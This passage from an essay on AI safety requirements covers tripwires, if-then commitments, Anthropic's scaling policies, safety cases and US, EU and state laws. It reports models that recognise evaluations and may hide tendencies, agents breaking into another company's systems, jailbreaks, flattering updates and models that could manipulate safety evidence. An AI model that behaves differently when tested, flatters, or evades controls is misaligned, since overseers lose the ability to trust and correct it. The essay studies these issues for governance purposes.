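Counting revisions is a weak test, however, because a company can revise a policy often and make it more lenient each time. An outsider has to look at the direction of the changes and the reasons for them.

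### Requirements that fit the product

Critics of building first suspect that the requirements will describe whatever the developer happened to build. Suppose the speaking model succeeds in seven of the fifty staged calls. Before the test, everyone at the company might have agreed that five successes would be alarming. Afterwards, with the training run paid for, someone will argue that the clerks were tired and that ten would be a fairer limit. Drug regulators guard against this kind of reasoning. Karnofsky notes that US approval generally requires studies that measure predefined indicators of health.

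Parnas and Clements described a less deliberate version of the problem, in which programmers who have no requirements document make requirements decisions by accident while they design. Vogelsang and Borg saw a similar risk with data scientists, who may choose a way of treating unusual data because it improves the model's score, without knowing enough about the business to judge the consequences. For a language model, the person who writes the instructions for rating example answers may be deciding how the model talks to a suicidal teenager without seeing this as a safety decision.

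A developer can answer much of this criticism by setting the pass mark after training but before testing, when it knows roughly what sort of model it has but not the result. This helps only with planned tests. When the red team finds an ability that nobody was looking for, the developer has to decide how much of it is too much having already seen the evidence.

Written records help with such surprises, but Parnas and Clements's advice to fake a rational process needs care here. They wanted teams to rewrite their documents as though the latest version had been the plan all along. This makes the documents easier for new programmers to follow, but a regulator needs to know that the limit used to be five. Their advice to record every rejected alternative, with the reasons, is more useful for safety.

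### Best answers and worst answers

A good test score can also hide occasional bad failures. A benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models, usually produces an average. Two models that both answer 97% of the questions correctly get the same score, even if one makes harmless mistakes and the other tells a caller how to empty somebody's account.

For a safeguard, the rare failures matter most. If the block on copied voices works 98% of the time and criminals make 10,000 attempts, about 200 get through. The right measure of a dangerous ability is the model's best performance, because a criminal can keep trying until the model succeeds.

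Developers can test for rare failures, but they need many tests. If a failure has probability p on each independent try, the chance of seeing none in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so a tester who sees no failures can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. If the model never fools a clerk in fifty calls, it might still do so in almost 6% of calls. To lower that limit to one in a million, the company would need about three million calls in which no clerk was fooled.

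Even then, the figure applies only to conditions like those in the test. One of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees described a model that did well in development but was useless once deployed, because staff had entered the training data to satisfy an incentive scheme. Red-teaming partly addresses this problem by searching for the worst inputs instead of sampling typical ones, but it doesn't produce a failure rate. Results can also be ambiguous, as in some tests of whether a model could help make a biological weapon.

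### Models that recognise a test

Tests also lose value if a model can recognise them, a worry that Dalrymple and colleagues raised. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one from each source, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the evaluation about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. The study did not test whether models behaved better when they recognised an evaluation, but a developer can no longer assume that good behaviour in a test will carry over to ordinary use.

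A model may conceal a tendency during testing. This is a problem for every approach that relies on testing, including specification-first practice, whose supporters also check the product at the end. It is a bigger problem for build-then-evaluate practice, because developers also use the test results to decide which requirements to write, and they won't know to write one about a tendency the tests missed. Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on real conversations. They can also watch for differences between behaviour in tests and behaviour after release, but this finds the problem only once the model is in use.

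### Failures that cannot be undone

Learning from failure requires that the first failure leave something to repair. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update because the model ran on computers it controlled. It could not have done so if it had published the model's files or if someone had stolen them. Lutz and Mikulski studied seven spacecraft, two of which NASA lost at Mars, and no new requirement could help those two. Karnofsky concedes that firm answers about some AI risks may not be available until systems that clearly pose them exist, by which time the danger may be significant. Harm can also begin before release, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation.

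The usual reply is to release the model in stages. If a few hundred customers have the speaking model and one of them uses it to commit fraud, the bank can refund the victim and the company can fix the block before millions of people have access. Staged release works for harms that grow with the number of users, but it offers much less protection against a harm that needs only one user, such as the release of a dangerous virus, because that user might be among the first few hundred.

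Under Boehm's rule, developers would settle the requirement in such cases before the training run, because an irreversible failure is the greatest risk in the project. Karnofsky objects that waiting for high assurance could take decades, and that such a long delay is unrealistic. His objection depends on a judgement about what companies and governments will tolerate. People who believe that a long delay is achievable, or that the harm would be bad enough to justify trying for one, have no reason to accept the objection.

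## The case for if-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a requirement that a developer writes now and that takes effect when a model gains a specified capability. In a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky described its three elements: a capability, the safeguards it requires, and a delay to release or further development if those safeguards are not ready in time. The invented requirement for the speaking model has this form, because if five staged calls succeeded, the developer would have to hold back the voice feature until the block on copied voices worked.

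An if-then commitment does not require anyone to predict when a capability will arrive. US regulators had to set a year by which cars must brake automatically for pedestrians, and they proposed a later one when the technology lagged. An if-then commitment describes a capability instead of setting a date, and until a model fits the description, the developer only has to test for it. Karnofsky therefore hoped that people who expect dangerous models very soon and people who expect none for decades could agree on the same commitment. It would bring safeguards soon if dangerous models are near, and would otherwise place little burden on developers.

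The promise to delay matters because a safeguard may take a year to build, while a new ability can appear during a single training run. Without that promise, a company could discover the ability, announce that it was working on the safeguard, and keep selling the model in the meantime.

### From trigger to consequence

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could act as an expert adviser to someone who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. Few people have the expertise to do this, and even fewer would want to. A widely available model with the same expertise would give every determined user an adviser.

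Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers a commitment a "tripwire". In this case, it is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he suggests that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that a substantial chance might mean more than 10%. Figures like these give a developer and an outsider a reasonable chance of agreeing on what to look for. But Karnofsky doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic, so they could still disagree about which weapons to consider.

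**The test.** The obvious experiment is to give novices the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group who have only textbooks and a search engine. Nobody can run it, because it would involve making and releasing real weapons. Karnofsky suggests several substitutes:

- Novices could attempt harmless laboratory tasks that are about as difficult as the real ones.
- A human expert could play the part of a future model in a chat with novices, which would show where advice helps most.
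- The model could answer questions about chemistry and biology.

Companies mostly relied on question-and-answer tests, which are quick and cheap to run. A poor score is good evidence that the model is far from the tripwire, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the model has reached it, since answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through months of work.

The developer may release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting such advice. In 2024, users could get round a model's trained refusals with "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that lead it to break its rules. A red team would therefore attack the safeguards, and the developer would accept them only if the attacks failed. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has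 the weights can undo the refusal training. For the same reason, the developer could not publish the weights.

A developer that cannot provide both safeguards may not release the model or even store it. Taken literally, this rule would require a company with weak security to delete a model it had just paid to train. Karnofsky therefore expects developers to pause when they see warning signs, before a model reaches the tripwire.

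The commitment also helps a company plan. If its staff expect the capability in two years, they can work out how many security engineers to hire now. A developer can write the commitment without knowing when the capability will arrive, but it needs a rough forecast of the date to have the safeguards ready and avoid a long delay.

### What makes a good tripwire

By late 2024, most proposed tripwires came from AI companies, which had given little explanation of how they chose them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggested five criteria:

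- There is a plausible account of how a model with the capability would put society at risk.
- Reducing the risk could require safeguards that are difficult to provide.
- Without them, the damage could be very high, with a real possibility of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing over $10 billion.
- The description is clear enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
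- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

These criteria exclude many requirements that are still worth having. Karnofsky gives the example of fraud. After the first incidents, banks would spend more on detecting it, perhaps using the same AI, and might contain the problem before the damage grew too large. The speaking model would probably fail the third criterion for that reason. If the company can block copied voices at little expense, the model also fails the second, because the company can add the block without waiting for a test result.

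Karnofsky proposed six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one covering help to non-experts and the other help to state programmes. Two concern cyberattacks, one concerns much cheaper mass persuasion, and one concerns the automation of AI research.

To describe abilities that no model yet had, Karnofsky mostly started from people who already had them. He asked what would happen if a model matched a certain kind of human expert and anyone could run many copies of it. This is a practical way to write a requirement early, because testers can compare the model with a real expert. It does not work for abilities beyond any human's, so for those he looked for something to measure, such as the number of votes a persuasion campaign changes per dollar. He presented his list of six abilities as a sketch, and nobody had yet published an in-depth analysis of the threat behind any of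 them.

### How companies adopted the idea

The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. Karnofsky helped develop it. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked developers to state their limits (the dangerous capabilities), evaluations, protections and response. These correspond to the capability, test, safeguard and consequence in the speaking model's requirement. METR added a fifth element, accountability, so that outsiders could tell whether a company was keeping its commitments.

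Anthropic (2023) had put the first such policy into effect a week earlier, on September 19. Its AI safety levels (ASLs) loosely follow US biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous organisms.

| Level | What the model can do | Protection against theft | Conditions for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, like a program that only plays chess | None | None |
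| ASL-2 | Early signs of danger, such as weapons information too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic attackers | Trained refusals, usage rules and automatic detection of harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help | Security that most criminal and terrorist groups are unlikely to defeat, and that states could defeat only at significant expense | Experts try to get seriously dangerous help from the model and fail |
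| ASL-4 | Left for Anthropic to define before it first trained an ASL-3 model | Undefined | Undefined |

Anthropic pointed out a weakness in the comparison with laboratories. Biologists wrote the highest biosafety levels for organisms that exist, but nobody had built an ASL-3 or ASL-4 model. Anthropic compared its position to "building the airplane while flying it." It defined only one level ahead and expected any definition of the more distant levels to go out of date. The policy is therefore limited evidence that requirements can be written early, since Anthropic was describing the next step from a model it already had.

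The Carnegie Endowment paper compares this policy with the two that followed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. The company could release a model only if its rating with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, described "critical capability levels" but let the company choose the safeguards case by case. Outsiders could try to judge whether a model had reached one of those levels, but they had no fixed standard for judging the company's response.

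In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to publish frameworks of this kind before a summit in France the following year. The signatories included Amazon, Meta, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which the companies agree to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. If they cannot keep the risk below a threshold, they are not to develop or release the model. The companies made these promises voluntarily and set their own thresholds. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

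Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024; December 2025 edition) counts twelve published frameworks. Nine contain capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists some signatories, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI, without a framework.

METR and Karnofsky both expected voluntary promises to be too weak in the long run and wanted regulation to follow, and some now has. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so they have to write about a capability before their own model has it.

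A company that delays alone may also fall behind less careful rivals. For this case, METR suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue if it openly said that continuing was no longer safe. The same concern led Anthropic to withdraw its unilateral commitments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

### A margin for late tests

A model can pass a capability threshold between two tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy was meant to prevent this by requiring tests at regular intervals and setting the warning level below the threshold. The policy defined both the intervals and this safety margin in effective compute.

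Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. It understates progress because better methods achieve more with the same amount of calculation. Effective compute accounts for these methods. It is roughly the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without them. If a company doubles its compute and also finds a method that halves the compute needed for a given result, effective compute rises by a factor of 2 × 2 = 4. Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from the model's performance, such as its error in predicting text.

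Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also promised to test every three months, because new tools and further training can improve a finished model. OpenAI's first framework required new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled.

The alarm was supposed to go off at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose that danger begins at 600 units, so the alarm should go off at 100. The worst time to test a model would be at 99 units, just before it could set off the alarm.

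| Effective compute at the test | With a sixfold margin (alarm at 100) | With no margin (alarm at 600) |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | No alarm | No alarm |
| 396 | Alarm, with the model still below the dangerous level | No alarm |
| 1,584 | Not reached, because training has paused | Alarm, with the model far above the dangerous level |

If tests come after every k-fold rise in effective compute and the safety margin is m-fold, the alarm comes at k/m of the dangerous level at the latest. Anthropic tested after every fourfold rise and had a sixfold margin, so its latest possible alarm was at two-thirds of the dangerous level. Effective compute could then rise by another factor of 1.5 before the model became dangerous, which allowed training to continue while staff finished the tests. With a margin smaller than fourfold, a model could pass one test and be dangerous by the next.

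Anthropic later estimated that the effective compute of the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that average pace, the sixfold margin of an early alarm would have given the company about six months to prepare its safeguards, and the 1.5-fold margin of a late one about six weeks. A single large training run could use up either margin faster.

If the alarm went off before the security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the model. The company could write new tests if the alarm had been set too cautiously. If the model was close to the dangerous level, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would immediately restrict access to the model's weights, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

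The arithmetic works, but it relies on two assumptions: that dangerous abilities grow fairly smoothly with effective compute, and that somebody knows what a model looks like when it is one-sixth of the way to being dangerous. Nobody could check the second assumption, because there was no dangerous model to measure back from.

Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in October 2024. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) explains that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large the margin should be. Staff would instead informally forecast how much a model might improve before the next round of tests. The company still used a fourfold rise as a signal for thorough testing, but it lengthened the three-month interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to test often when they could have been improving the tests.

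Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because such tests might miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each version. It continued to describe dangerous capabilities in advance, although it later reworded several thresholds.

### Missing capabilities and inconclusive tests

An if-then commitment can take effect only if someone has written down the capability that triggers it and can detect that capability. Critics can therefore object that such commitments need a complete list of dangerous capabilities and a working test for each, and that nobody has either.

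The lists are incomplete. In 2023, Anthropic said it did not expect its tests to be comprehensive and had chosen dangers that seemed likely to arise first and that it could hope to assess. METR's comparison shows similar choices by other companies. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover chemical or biological weapons, but only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's list manipulation, although persuasion was one of Karnofsky's six tripwires. Anthropic considered persuasion in 2024 but decided it was not yet understood well enough to include. A coding agent that became good at talking employees into running forbidden commands might not reach any threshold in most of these frameworks.

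Karnofsky replies that perfect foresight is unnecessary because different dangers often call for the same safeguards. Strong security protects a model from thieves whether they want it for weapons or for something nobody has thought of. This is a good answer for theft, but a filter that screens for questions about weapons will not stop a fraudster. Also, if a weapons capability triggers the stronger security, that security helps against an unlisted danger only if the weapons capability arrives first.

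Anthropic's 2024 policy required staff to make a convincing case that no untested route to catastrophe carried a substantial risk. Staff could no longer just assume that their list of routes to test was complete, and critics could point to gaps in it. But staff and critics could still miss the same gap.

Some harms are poorly suited to if-then commitments. Karnofsky thinks these commitments suit dangers that could cause a small number of large catastrophes, which people have to prevent. When harm builds up through many small incidents, he thinks it may be better to notice the problem and react. The OpenAI update that made its model flatter users is arguably an example of harm that builds up this way. Combining the two approaches is sensible, because if-then commitments cover irreversible failures, which reacting afterwards handles worst.

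The lack of reliable tests may be the more serious problem. METR warned in 2023 that developers might never find measures that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms. Question tests, for instance, stop being reassuring once models do well on them. Karnofsky proposed backing up such tests with "limit evals", the hardest tests a developer could practically run. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. A model that passed might still be unable to help a real attacker, but developers would have no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky argues that they should then assume there is a strong possibility that it could, and act accordingly.

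Anthropic adopted a similar rule in 2024. The company would treat a model as having passed a threshold unless staff could show that it was far enough below. An inconclusive test therefore leads to more protection, so the scheme can work even if tests are not always conclusive. However, a developer may spend money and time protecting a harmless model.

The rule does not help when a test misses an ability that somebody later brings out. Developers can reduce this risk by having skilled testers work on a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests. Even so, Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. He accepts that if-then commitments are unlikely to be cautious enough for some people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

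## The case for requiring a safety argument instead of fixed rules

In 2024, Anthropic began treating a model as dangerous unless staff could show otherwise, which moved the burden of proof onto the developer. Supporters of safety cases want to apply that principle to safety as a whole. A regulator would state in advance which harm must not happen, and the developer could not release a model until it had argued convincingly that the model was unlikely to cause that harm. The developer would choose its tests and safeguards later, when it knew what the model could do.

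The regulator would therefore write only two of a requirement's five parts, the harm and the consequence. The capability, the test and the safeguard would stay open until the model existed. Nobody would have to guess years ahead which test will still be informative, but developers would have a lot of freedom in how they argued that their model was safe.

### A safety case for the speaking model

Most safety cases start from one broad claim and divide it into narrower ones that evidence can support directly. If the company with the speaking model wanted to sell its voice feature to the public, a very short case might look like this:

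| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Selling the voice feature will not make it noticeably easier for thieves to empty bank accounts by telephone |
| Argument | Thieves would have to use the company's service or steal the model. The service blocks any copied voice without its owner's recorded consent, and the model's files are too well protected for thieves to take |
| Evidence | Professional testers got one copied voice past the block in 3,000 attempts; a security firm tried to reach the files and failed |
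| Assumptions | The testers tried as hard as thieves would; thieves cannot fake the recorded consent |

The assumption about consent is weak, because a thief could fake the recording with another company's voice software. Setting out the argument this way lets a reviewer see which part depends on that assumption and ask for more evidence, such as a check of the owner's identity document, but it does not remove the risk.

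In the relation D, S ⊨ R, the claim corresponds to R and the assumptions to D, but the evidence only makes the claim likely.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that a developer of advanced AI could make. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards, perhaps because bank clerks always recognise its copied voices. Once the copies improve, the developer could switch to a control argument, that the block stops thieves from using them. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would behave well even though it could do harm. A deference argument relies on the judgement of other AI systems that people have good reason to trust. The claim about bank accounts stays the same whichever argument the developer uses, so supporters think a regulator can write it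 before the capability exists.

### Offshore oil and the edge of a cliff

British regulators developed safety cases for industries in which a single accident can kill many people. Operators of nuclear plants and large chemical works were already writing them when the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha exploded in July 1988, killing 167 people. Workers had removed a pump's safety valve for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before and missed the weaknesses in its safety management that Lord Cullen's public inquiry later identified.

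Cullen's 1990 report recommended that operators show how they had identified and controlled the major hazards of each platform. Under regulations that followed in 1992, an operator had to send a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, and could not run the platform until the regulator accepted the case.

A 2001 paper on goal-based regulation by Penny, Eaton and colleagues uses the example of a cliff. A prescriptive rule requires the cliff's owner to put a rail one metre high along the edge. A goal-based rule requires the owner to prevent people from falling off, which the owner might do with a rail, a hedge or a path further inland. Prescriptive rules are based on past experience, so they can go out of date in an industry that changes quickly. They also shift responsibility to whoever wrote them, because an owner who has installed the rail has obeyed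 the law even if people still fall.

Fixed rules are easier to check, however. An inspector can measure a rail in a minute, but judging whether a hedge is good enough takes expertise and may lead to a dispute. For this reason, the US braking standard specifies details such as the mannequin and the dry road, so that anyone with a test track can find out whether a car passes.

The goal-based approach is attractive for frontier AI because the technology changes faster than offshore drilling. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed that developers use safety cases for their own decisions and suggested that governments might later require them. Researchers then began to write parts of such cases. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) published a template for arguing that a model is too weak at hacking to add much risk. Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025) sketched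 a control argument for an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might leak secret data. A red team would build a version of the agent that tries to leak data, and the developer would measure how often the safeguards catch it. The argument holds only if the red team draws out the agent's full ability to leak data and the safeguards work as well in ordinary use as in the test.

These papers show that researchers can write down a safety argument about a narrow risk. Because they are templates and sketches, they are much weaker evidence that a developer could complete a convincing case covering every serious risk from a general-purpose model.

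### From lists of controls to strong arguments

In October 2024, Anthropic moved its frontier safety framework in this direction by replacing prespecified tests with what it called an affirmative case. It credits safety case methods as an inspiration for the change. In the same update, it stopped prescribing particular safeguards for ASL-3 and instead described the standard they had to meet.

The 2026 version went further. Anthropic still uses its safety levels to describe the protections it has in place today, but it found lists of controls for future capabilities "overly rigid". It now states what a developer should be able to argue when a model reaches each threshold. Three of the four thresholds are summarised here:

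| When a model can | The developer should argue that |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the model |
| Plausibly sabotage an organisation that relies on it heavily and gives it access to sensitive assets | It will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
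| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | No user, thief or company insider will become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe, and the model is unlikely to cause one by itself |

The policy also lists what each argument will probably need. For known weapons, that includes precautions against opportunistic theft and evidence that jailbreaks are hard to sustain. A developer that found a better way to support the claim could use it instead. Anthropic hopes the recommendations will become more specific as people learn more.

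Anthropic recommends these arguments for the whole industry, but because it is concerned about competitors, it does not promise to follow the recommendation alone. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI point out that the previous version of the company's policy promised an affirmative case once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher there, and that the new version does not. Anthropic does commit to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that sets out its reasoning about the remaining risks and explains whether the benefits justify them. An oil company may not operate its platform without an accepted safety case, whereas Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision on its reports themselves.

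### What the laws settle

According to Williams and Freund, company frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. All three require developers to explain their approach to severe risks, but differ in how much of the content they prescribe.

| Measure | What it settles | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Which catastrophes count, which topics the framework must cover, and the duty to follow it | Capability thresholds, tests, safeguards and the acceptable level of risk |
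| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents | Much the same |
| EU code of practice | Four kinds of risk that every signatory must assess, and a written justification for release | The exact risk levels, most safeguards and the acceptable level of risk |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain causes, including expert-level help with weapons and a model escaping its developer's control. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. But the law does not require the framework to be strict enough to keep the risk low, so a developer can comply by following a weak one.

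The New York legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that was closer to a goal-based rule. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and made the law more like California's.

The EU code comes closest to requiring a safety case. The four risks it names are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. A signatory must explain to the EU's AI Office why a model's remaining risks are acceptable, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. For the speaking model, one such condition might be that thieves learn to fake recorded consent. The code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories need only publish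 summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Developers can satisfy several of these requirements with one document, as OpenAI aims to do with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. METR (2025) published a template that any company can fill in, based mainly on the EU code and to a lesser extent on SB 53, but warned that it did not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels. A company could therefore have a complete framework and still lack a good argument that its models are safe.

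Unlike the offshore rules for platforms, none of the three measures requires a regulator to accept the developer's argument before release. Britain, where the offshore rules originated, has not extended them to AI either. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists gaps in regulation, including safety evidence before release, independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop developers.

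### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, criticised safety cases in a 2011 paper on their use in certification. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson wanted engineers to look instead for ways the system could cause harm, as an STPA analyst does when checking each command. She also found little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents.

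The best-known example of the problem is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. They had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left over 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% "unclassified". The analysts had assessed the part of the aircraft where the fire probably started, but had wrongly judged a fire there improbable.

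The people who wrote the safety case missed a chance to find the dangerous pipe, and the case may have made things worse by giving officials a reason to stop looking. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be shorter, written by people who know the aircraft, and renamed "risk cases" to focus their writers on danger.

Clymer and colleagues used the same term, "risk case", for a separate document that argues against the developer's safety case. They suggested that regulators read the two together. Bloomfield and colleagues' "defeaters", the written reasons to doubt an argument, serve a similar purpose. Both remedies give somebody the job of finding fault, which directly addresses Leveson's objection if the critics have enough time and information.

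AI developers are at least as exposed to this bias as BAE Systems was, because they usually write the argument after paying for a training run, when they have a product to sell. A model that helps to write its own safety case might also deliberately mislead everyone, a risk that no aircraft manufacturer faced. Anthropic expects that, once models can automate research, they may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence. It therefore calls for very high standards of evidence at that point.

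### Who judges the argument

Anthropic also acknowledges that if a policy doesn't specify the tests and safeguards, developers may have very different ideas of what a good assessment looks like. Two companies could both believe they had made a "strong argument" even if one had run a month of attacks and the other a week of question-and-answer tests.

An outsider could also disagree with either company about whether it had complied, so "make a strong argument" does not count as a written requirement by itself. The offshore rules do count because they name a regulator to judge each platform's safety case. Anyone can find out whether the regulator has accepted it, even if they disagree about how safe the platform is.

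Anthropic similarly proposes that third parties should ideally decide which developers have to make these arguments and which arguments are good enough. In the meantime, it proposes voluntary reviews by independent bodies. Its own policy sets fairly demanding terms for such reviews. Reviewers must understand how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, and they may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They see almost all of the Risk Report and have 30 days to comment publicly. They can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

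Williams and Freund think the policy still relies mostly on self-reporting. It requires an outside review only when a report covers a model that has passed the threshold for automated research and omits information that matters for judging the risk. Anthropic largely decides whether both conditions apply. In April 2026, it also gave the power to request a review to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board. Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations exist for this kind of work. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them, for example by committing to use them.

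Outside review can fail, as it did with the Nimrod. The Ministry of Defence employed QinetiQ as an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ signed off the safety case when it should not have. Reviewers therefore need independence, access and the will to object, and AI companies have so far provided these unevenly. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the science of outside evaluation and the independence of the people doing it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers the same access as employees, but the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

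Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. But an auditor hired by the developer can only advise unless someone has the power to block a release after a bad audit.

### Official hazard levels

Some critics think developers should not choose the content at all. In a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and others urged Congress to let the government set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. They argued that technology companies could not be trusted to write their own rules.

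*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned US proposal from November 2026, would create a common scale of hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the scale, check it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners would work inside AI companies, with full access to their models and facilities, to check that the safeguards matched the risk.

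This would largely solve the problem that Anthropic acknowledged, since two companies with equally dangerous models would have to provide the same safeguards. It would also make it harder for a developer to adjust its standard to suit a finished model. But the agencies would have to write down in six months what Anthropic tried for more than two years to specify for future models before giving up. They could revise the levels later, but if Congress wrote the details into law, Karnofsky's warning about the political difficulty of changing rules would apply.

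Congress has several intermediate options. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards and put government evaluators inside the companies. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release but have independent organisations check the models. The FRONTIER Act would also use independent organisations, but without binding federal safety standards. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim considers a very long wait given the pace of AI.

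The November proposal is modeled partly on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities, which depend mainly on how much radioactive material a facility holds. An operator can measure that amount before starting work, but AI has no equally simple quantity to measure. The department also requires operators of facilities above the lowest hazard level to write a safety analysis, with more detail where the danger is greater, and it must approve the analysis before a new facility can operate. If the agencies copied this whole arrangement, AI developers would face official hazard levels and would still have to make a safety argument.

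## Whether the behaviour of a learned system can be specified

Whichever approach a developer takes, someone has to judge whether the model behaved as it should, which requires a description of good behaviour. Supporters of specification-first practice want to write most of that description before training. Others doubt that anyone could, since learned systems are most useful for jobs that people cannot put into rules. Pedestrian detection in cars is a good first case, because the detector has a single job and engineers have tried hard to specify it.

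### What counts as a pedestrian

Under ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, engineers check each stage of development against the previous stage's specification, so every software component needs a complete specification. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, assessed which of the standard's software requirements suit a trained component. They argued that a pedestrian detector may have no complete specification. People seem to grasp categories like "pedestrian" partly from examples, so rules alone do not capture them. Carmakers use machine learning for the same reason, since a programmer who had the full rule could write it as code.

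Rules can partly define a pedestrian. Anything standing upright with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected, is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this rule leaves out people in wheelchairs. Anything eight feet (2.4 metres) tall or more is almost certainly not a pedestrian, but this rule doesn't distinguish people from dustbins. Rules about body parts also need definitions of those parts, and an arm is no easier to define in pixels than a person is.

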